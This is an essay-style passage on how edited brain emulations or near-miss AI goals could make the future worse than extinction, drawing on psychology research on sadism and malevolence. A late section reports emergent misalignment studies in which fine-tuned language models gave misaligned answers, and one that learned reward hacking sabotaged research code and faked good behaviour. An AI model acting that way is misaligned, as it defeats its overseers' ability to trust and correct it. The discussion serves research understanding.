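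In a 2026 forum debate, people argued about whether drifting values are a loss at all. The opening essay described a hypothetical society with powerful, obedient AI and the technology to rewrite human drives. At each step, a majority approves a modest change, and the AI then serves the altered majority. After enough steps, the society has nothing in common with ours, and we would reject it even if we fully understood it. The author put the chance of something like this at roughly 50%, which he called an informed guess. A single emulation's values could drift in the same way if each version had to satisfy only the version before it.

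One critic thought the essay had confused changes in what people ultimately want with changes in how they try to get it. He thought it was good for people to revise their methods as they learn more about the world. But he considered changes in their ultimate goals, which often happen for no reason, almost always bad, and thought sensible people would anticipate them and lock their goals in place. He expected a well-designed AI to reach the same conclusion.

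The author replied that human wants don't divide so neatly. Evolution gave us thirst and hunger as if they were ends in themselves, and people now pay for drugs that reduce their hunger to become healthier or slimmer. Many religious people want to become better people, which includes wanting different things. The critic answered that someone who takes a drug to reduce hunger is only trading one benefit for another, and that doesn't change what she ultimately wants.

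The critic's distinction is useful but would be hard to apply to a scanned brain, because a list of neurons and connections doesn't show which wants are ultimate. Technicians might lock so many in place that Ruth could never outgrow a prejudice, or so few that she could lose her sympathy through a series of reasonable steps. It might be safer to protect only a few things, such as her concern for what others want, and leave the rest of her free to change.

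Whether her descendants' strangeness is itself a loss depends on what we value. A society of contented creatures who share none of our interests would be a loss to someone who shares Adams's loyalty to the human project, but not to someone who values only happiness. The essay's author said he wouldn't much mind if humanity spread out among the stars and split into many different kinds of people, provided he could be confident that each thing he'd miss survived in at least some of them. He worried that everyone would change together before anyone had left for the stars.

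## How a changed human mind could do worse than leave nothing

A powerful mind that loses a value usually produces waste. To make the future worse than extinction, it has to cause misery that outweighs the value of everything else it does. The commenter in the 2016 exchange thought blind selection was overwhelmingly likely to produce an upload capable of this, because the upload would lose its compassion but keep its interest in people, along with some sadism or desire for power.

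His argument depends on which motives remain after the editing. An AI that wants only paperclips might kill everyone for raw materials, but it would then have no reason to make more people. Human motives are mostly about other people. Suppose Victor, a schoolteacher, likes company, likes getting his way, and slightly enjoys it when a smug colleague fails. He also feels sorry for her, so he never tries to make her fail. If an enhancement removes the sympathy and leaves the rest, his existing motives are enough to make him dangerous once he is too powerful for anyone to stop.

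### Almost human values

The same worry applies to AI in general, and Tomasik sets it out in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. A near miss is a goal close enough to human values to involve people, but wrong in a way that harms them. This is very unlikely if nobody tries to give an AI human values, because the AI's goals will have nothing to do with us, and it can't happen if the attempt succeeds perfectly. The risk is highest somewhere in between. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of either 0% or 100%.

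An emulation would start at the other end of this curve, with human values, so the first changes would move it towards the dangerous middle. Further changes might move it past the middle by destroying its interest in people altogether. If so, a thoroughly damaged emulation is more likely than a partly damaged one to leave an empty future, and less likely to leave a negative one.

In one of the essay's examples, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. The AI slightly misunderstands what makes a mind happy and builds vast numbers of minds with something like depression or schizophrenia. A well-meaning but modified emulation could make the same mistake when it designs companions for itself.

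In another example, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but a sign error makes it work to minimize everything we care about. The essay describes this scenario as hopefully unrealistic, but gives a real case in which a nearly correct reply did harm that pure gibberish would not have done. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign wrote that a phishing email was "legitimate" when, by his own account, he meant "illegitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account.

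People who mainly want to prevent suffering have the most to fear from a reversal. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could. Then an AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while the same AI with its goal reversed would create all the rest. On this simple calculation, giving the AI that goal does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above about one in a million.

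Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, advises AI designers to stay well away from any design that a simple error could turn into a fate worse than death. He considers adding a decoy goal that would make the AI avoid, above everything else, pieces of paper with a certain meaningless code on them. If an error reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with harmless paper. He thinks this would fail because the AI would realize that the decoy was the only reason anyone would ever make such paper, and would leave the decoy out of its successor.

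His preferred solution for an early AI is never to give it a full description of human values, especially the parts that specify which things are worse than death. Reversing the AI's goal then can't lead it to create hell, because the AI lacks the information needed to identify one.

Nobody can follow that advice with an emulation, because any scanned adult knows roughly what torture is and probably knows what would hurt her own sister most. But a brain doesn't seem to store its preferences as a single number whose sign an error could flip. If an error did reverse all of her preferences at once, she would want to fail at everything she tried, so she wouldn't be much of a threat to anyone.

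A local reversal is easier to imagine. Most people find it unpleasant to watch someone in pain, and an edit might make it pleasant while leaving the rest of the mind working. Something like this already happens in ordinary brains. In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006) had 32 volunteers play a money game, then scanned their brains while the other players received painful shocks. When the person in pain had played unfairly, the men showed less of the activity associated with sharing someone's pain and more activity in areas associated with reward. The reward activity was stronger in men who said they wanted revenge.

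Yudkowsky also worries about extortion. If an AI cares about human values, the most effective way to threaten it is to threaten whatever those values rate worst. Emulations look very exposed to this, since a rival who steals your daughter's file can threaten to make a thousand copies of her suffer. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) classes deliberately caused suffering as "agential", separately from suffering that is a by-product of another activity or occurs naturally. Suffering inflicted to carry out a threat would be agential even if the person inflicting it took no pleasure in it.

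Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are the worst cases overall. An AI that slightly misunderstands happiness might still know enough to avoid the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximizer wouldn't object to simulating people in unbearable pain if the results were useful. In the Reducing Suffering essay, he also says that drifting human values are probably less dangerous than an AI near miss, because human brains are much alike and basic instincts rule out the worst goals. That is reassuring about ordinary people, but less so about an emulation after a hundred rounds of random edits, which could damage those instincts. Even undamaged instincts have limits, since many people have believed for centuries that a perfectly good God tortures most of humanity forever.

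### A mild taste for cruelty

Even a weak taste for cruelty can decide the outcome once a mind has satisfied its other wants. Suppose Victor values play and company, and both satiate in the same way as the goods in the earlier budget example. He spends x units on play, y on company and c on hurting people, out of a total budget B. Before the enhancement, his goal is

U = ½(1 − exp(−x)) + ½(1 − exp(−y)) − c.

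The enhancement removes his compassion and leaves a slight pleasure in cruelty:

V = ½(1 − exp(−x)) + ½(1 − exp(−y)) + 0.05c.

An empty world scores zero on both. With a budget of 2, the modified Victor spends one unit each on play and company. A little more of either would then be worth about 0.18 a unit to him, while cruelty is worth 0.05, so he spends nothing on cruelty. Once he has about 2.3 units each of play and company, more of either is worth only 0.05 a unit, so he spends everything beyond the first 4.6 units on cruelty.

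| Budget | Spent on cruelty | Score by the modified goal | Score by the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.17 | −4.5 |
| 100 | 95.4 | 5.67 | −94.5 |

The outcome becomes worse than nothing once the budget reaches about 5.5. With 10 units, cruelty improves the modified Victor's own score by only 0.18 compared with leaving people alone, but does thirty times as much harm by his original standard. As in the earlier budget example, his purchases on a small budget wouldn't reveal the change.

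The result holds unless Victor's taste for cruelty wears off early. If he loses interest after a tenth of a unit, he spends the rest of a budget of 10 on play and company, and the original score is about +0.89. If the taste wears off only as fast as his taste for play and company, he still spends 1.8 units on cruelty, and the score is −0.8. A larger budget then lowers the score further, because he puts a third of each additional unit into cruelty.

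A little remaining compassion can also prevent the disaster. Originally, Victor's aversion to cruelty subtracted a full point per unit. If the enhancement leaves him with 6% of that aversion, each unit subtracts 0.06 and the pleasure adds 0.05, so he never spends anything on cruelty, however rich he becomes. If he keeps less than 5%, the remaining compassion only delays the cruelty. At 4%, for example, each unit gives him a net pleasure of 0.01, and he starts being cruel at a budget of about 7.8. At a budget of 10, the original score is −1.2.

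So the commenter's outcome requires only that a person's compassion be weaker than their pleasure in hurting people, and that this pleasure last as long as their resources do. In the earlier invented example, a hundred rounds of selection left compassion at about the 5th percentile of ordinary people, but most people at that level presumably still dislike cruelty more than they enjoy it.

### How common are these motives?

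*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) defines malevolence by four traits that psychologists have studied extensively. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people for personal gain, and narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance. Psychopathy combines callousness and lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's suffering. All four traits vary in degree, and mild forms are common.

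Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the test used. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies and estimated that 4.5% of adults have psychopathy. Counting only studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the standard clinical test, they got 1.2%. There is no comparable figure for sadism, partly because psychologists have only recently begun to study it outside prisons and clinics.

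In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Buckels, Jones and Paulhus asked 71 people to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs in a modified coffee grinder, helping someone else kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or putting a hand in ice water. About a quarter chose to kill the bugs themselves, and they scored higher on sadism than the others. A hidden barrier in the grinder kept the bugs alive. In a second experiment, people could blast an innocent opponent with noise. Several kinds of callous people did this when it was easy, but only the sadists would do a boring task first to earn the chance.

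This suggests that not caring about pain is different from wanting to cause it. In the example, someone who doesn't care has a coefficient of 0 on cruelty and devotes no resources to it. The patients with brain injuries and dementia described earlier seem closer to this case, since many of them stopped caring, but the studies don't describe any who started to enjoy hurting others.

It's also unclear whether a taste for cruelty would keep growing with a person's resources. In eight studies with 2,255 participants, Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019, *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*) found that more sadistic people enjoyed aggression more at the time but felt worse afterwards. That might limit how much cruelty they want. But Albert Speer claimed that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of his would-be assassins' executions. An edit that removed boredom would also remove one of the limits on cruelty.

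O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection*, found no consistent relationship between intelligence and Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy. An experimenter who selected ordinary people only for ability would therefore probably neither favour malevolent minds nor get rid of them. Random edits might have a different effect, because a change that makes a brain smarter needn't resemble the differences between clever people and everyone else.

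The malevolent traits tend to go together, and some psychologists think they share a common core. If that core has a fairly simple basis in the brain, one unlucky edit could raise callousness, spite and sadism at once. That would be worse than the commenter's scenario, which only requires the sadism to survive.

### Malevolent people and power

Malevolent people matter more if they tend to end up in charge. Althaus and Baumann argue that such people want power more than others do and will do more to get it. They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who all seem to have taken pleasure in torture. They also compare Stalin with Gorbachev, who broadly shared his ideology but did far less harm. They admit that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did terrible things, and that political instability both leads to atrocities and helps ruthless people gain power.

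Evidence from ordinary organizations is much weaker. In *Shall we serve the dark lords?* (2019), Landay, Harms and Credé combined studies of psychopathy and leadership and found a correlation of only about 0.07 between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Even a correlation that small can matter at the very top. If both traits follow bell curves, the most leadership-prone person in a million has about a 2.4% chance of being among the most psychopathic 1% of people, which is still small but more than double the chance for a random person.

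The first emulations might have as much power as any dictator, without having to win it. Althaus and Baumann therefore think it's crucial to screen the first people to have their brains scanned. They also see this as an unusually good opportunity, since excluding malevolent people at the start could mean almost no malevolent emulations in the whole population, at least until competition changes it.

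Screening would be hard because the most dangerous candidates are charming and have good self-control, so they have probably never received a diagnosis. If 1% of candidates are highly malevolent, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of everyone else, only about 0.1% of those who pass are malevolent. But if the malevolent candidates know how to answer the questions and the test catches only 20% of them, that rises to over 0.8%, hardly better than the 1% with no test. This is why Althaus and Baumann want research on measures that people can't fake, perhaps using brain scans.

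Examiners could also put a copy of an emulation in charge of a simulated prison, let it believe the prisoners were real and nobody was watching, and see what it did. They would have to repeat the test after each enhancement, since a decent volunteer could become malevolent later.

### Narrow training and broad malice in language models

Nobody has tested whether editing a human brain for one purpose would make it malicious in general, but researchers have seen something similar in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the retrained model's answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers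 to these questions.

The effect depended on the code's apparent purpose. The same insecure code didn't produce broad malice when the user in the training examples requested it for a class on computer security. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to sabotage research code and fake good behaviour. This training rewarded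 only high scores, so it is closer to selecting an emulation for ability than training on bad advice is.

One explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, including villains. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to such characters and grew stronger after the bad training. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues add that being bad in general is a simpler and more stable solution for training than being bad only about medicine.

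If human malevolence has a common core, a brain might generalize in a similar way. But people read about murderers all their lives without becoming murderous, and their ability to imagine a villain seems quite separate from what they want. Language models also lack the drives that evolution built into the human brain. Most of these experiments measured text, and a model that writes about enslaving people wouldn't necessarily spend resources on doing it. The results make it harder to assume that a narrow edit has narrow effects, but they are little evidence that an edited brain would become sadistic.

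### Most callous minds wouldn't bother

The 2016 author thought human malice made outcomes worse than extinction only *slightly* more likely with emulations, and several considerations support his view over the commenter's.

Indifference causes far more of the world's harm than cruelty does. Sotala and Gloor report an argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". We keep animals in terrible conditions because it's the cheapest way to produce meat, and if growing meat from cells became cheaper, most factory farms would probably close. Machines have similarly reduced the demand for forced labour. A very powerful mind will usually have a more efficient way of getting what it wants than making people suffer. Althaus and Baumann agree that many of the world's biggest problems come mainly from incompetence, indifference and failures to coordinate.

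A desire for power doesn't require suffering either. If Victor wants everyone to obey him, his subjects can still be contented, and if he can edit minds, he can make them glad to obey. This future would be bleak but probably not worse than extinction. Some people do want to dominate those who resist and who care about losing, but even that might only require Victor's subjects to lose many arguments.

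Wanting company is mostly a good sign, because miserable people are unpleasant to be around. If Victor's friend starts crying, he can restore her from a file he saved on a better day. He might also delete her mid-sentence because she bored him, which would be a terrible way to treat anyone but would add very little suffering to the total.

A sadist may not need real victims. If he enjoys the sight of someone begging, an unconscious puppet that begs convincingly would satisfy him, and it would probably need far less computing power than a complete emulated person. A sadist who cares only about appearances could therefore fill the world with fake misery, which harms nobody, much as a redefined concern for welfare could fill it with fake happiness. But some sadists would surely care whether the suffering is real, and puppets wouldn't satisfy them.

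Where many groups share power, a few kind ones could also create enough pleasure to outweigh the suffering caused by cruel ones. Sotala and Gloor describe an argument by Shulman that if pleasure and suffering take the same resources to produce, even a weak preference for kindness across a civilization would leave more pleasure than suffering overall. The argument fails if a single ruler without compassion prevents anyone from creating that pleasure.

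This makes it likely that most emulations without compassion would leave an empty or poor future, and makes "overwhelmingly likely" hard to defend. But Victor's example shows how few exceptions could make the average outcome negative. If most enhanced minds never develop his taste for cruelty, they score about 1 by the original standard. With a budget of 10, the average is then negative only if more than 18% of enhanced minds turn out like him. With a budget of 100, about 1% is enough. The required share falls because the example limits the good but not the harm. It would stop falling if more resources could also create unlimited good.

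Cruelty can also be popular, so it doesn't depend entirely on unusual individuals. Sotala and Gloor mention the Roman games and the widespread feeling that criminals deserve severe suffering. A society that could keep a murderer alive indefinitely might vote to punish him the whole time. It might also fill its computer games with conscious characters that players kill by the thousand, without anyone considering this cruel.

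### Harm without malice

A mind that doesn't care about others is safe only as long as it has no use for their suffering. An AI built from scratch might have no reason to use human minds as parts, but an emulation project is built from them. If Victor needs a million assistants, copies of people are the obvious choice, and he may not care how they feel.

Sotala and Gloor discuss two ways a superintelligent AI could produce outcomes worse than extinction, and a modified emulation without compassion could do both. The AI might build workers that feel pain, because pain guides behaviour effectively. Some psychologists think negative emotions prompt a specific response, such as running away, while positive ones encourage people to explore and build skills and friendships. A ruler who wants reliable workers without much independence might therefore give them only negative emotions. The AI might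 also simulate people in detail to study their psychology, then delete them.

Decent people could cause much of the same harm while trying to be careful. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, whom a company makes by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind barely works at first, and then for a long time it resembles a dream or a psychosis. Once she can think clearly, the company tests whether she's safe. It repeatedly tricks her into believing she has escaped, and if she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory and adjusts her brain. It makes her anxious or afraid whenever she has a forbidden thought. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values change.

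Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's creators wrong her in ten ways, including by destroying many earlier versions of her, deceiving her, confining her and making her work without pay. They want developers to solve these problems before going ahead, but they don't predict that a typical emulation would go through all this or say that ethical testing is impossible.

Anyone who hopes to prevent a Victor faces this conflict. Without the simulated prison, the interviews with a modified copy and the power to restore an earlier version, a cruel ruler would be more likely, but using these methods thoroughly could mean mistreating a great many innocent people. Examiners could avoid some of this mistreatment, for instance by filling the simulated prison with unconscious puppets so that only the copy in charge could suffer.

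The amount of suffering could be large. The experimenter described earlier, who ran a hundred rounds with a thousand copies each for a month, would create about 8,300 years of experience, or roughly a hundred human lifetimes. In Emma's story, the last stage of testing alone creates about ten billion years of experience, as much as everyone now alive goes through in fifteen months. If most of that experience were misery, creating it would be one of the worst things anyone had ever done.

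Whether the testing made the whole future negative would depend on what came afterwards. Suppose an hour of testing is ten times as bad as an hour of ordinary emulated life is good. The total is then positive only if each hour of testing leads to more than ten hours of ordinary life. One long period of testing followed by thousands of years in which billions of copies live decently would easily meet that condition. A company that tests a new version every month and soon deletes the old one might not. If the released copies are also miserable, which seems quite possible for the special editions that Emma's makers sell to armies and totalitarian governments, every hour of use makes the total worse.
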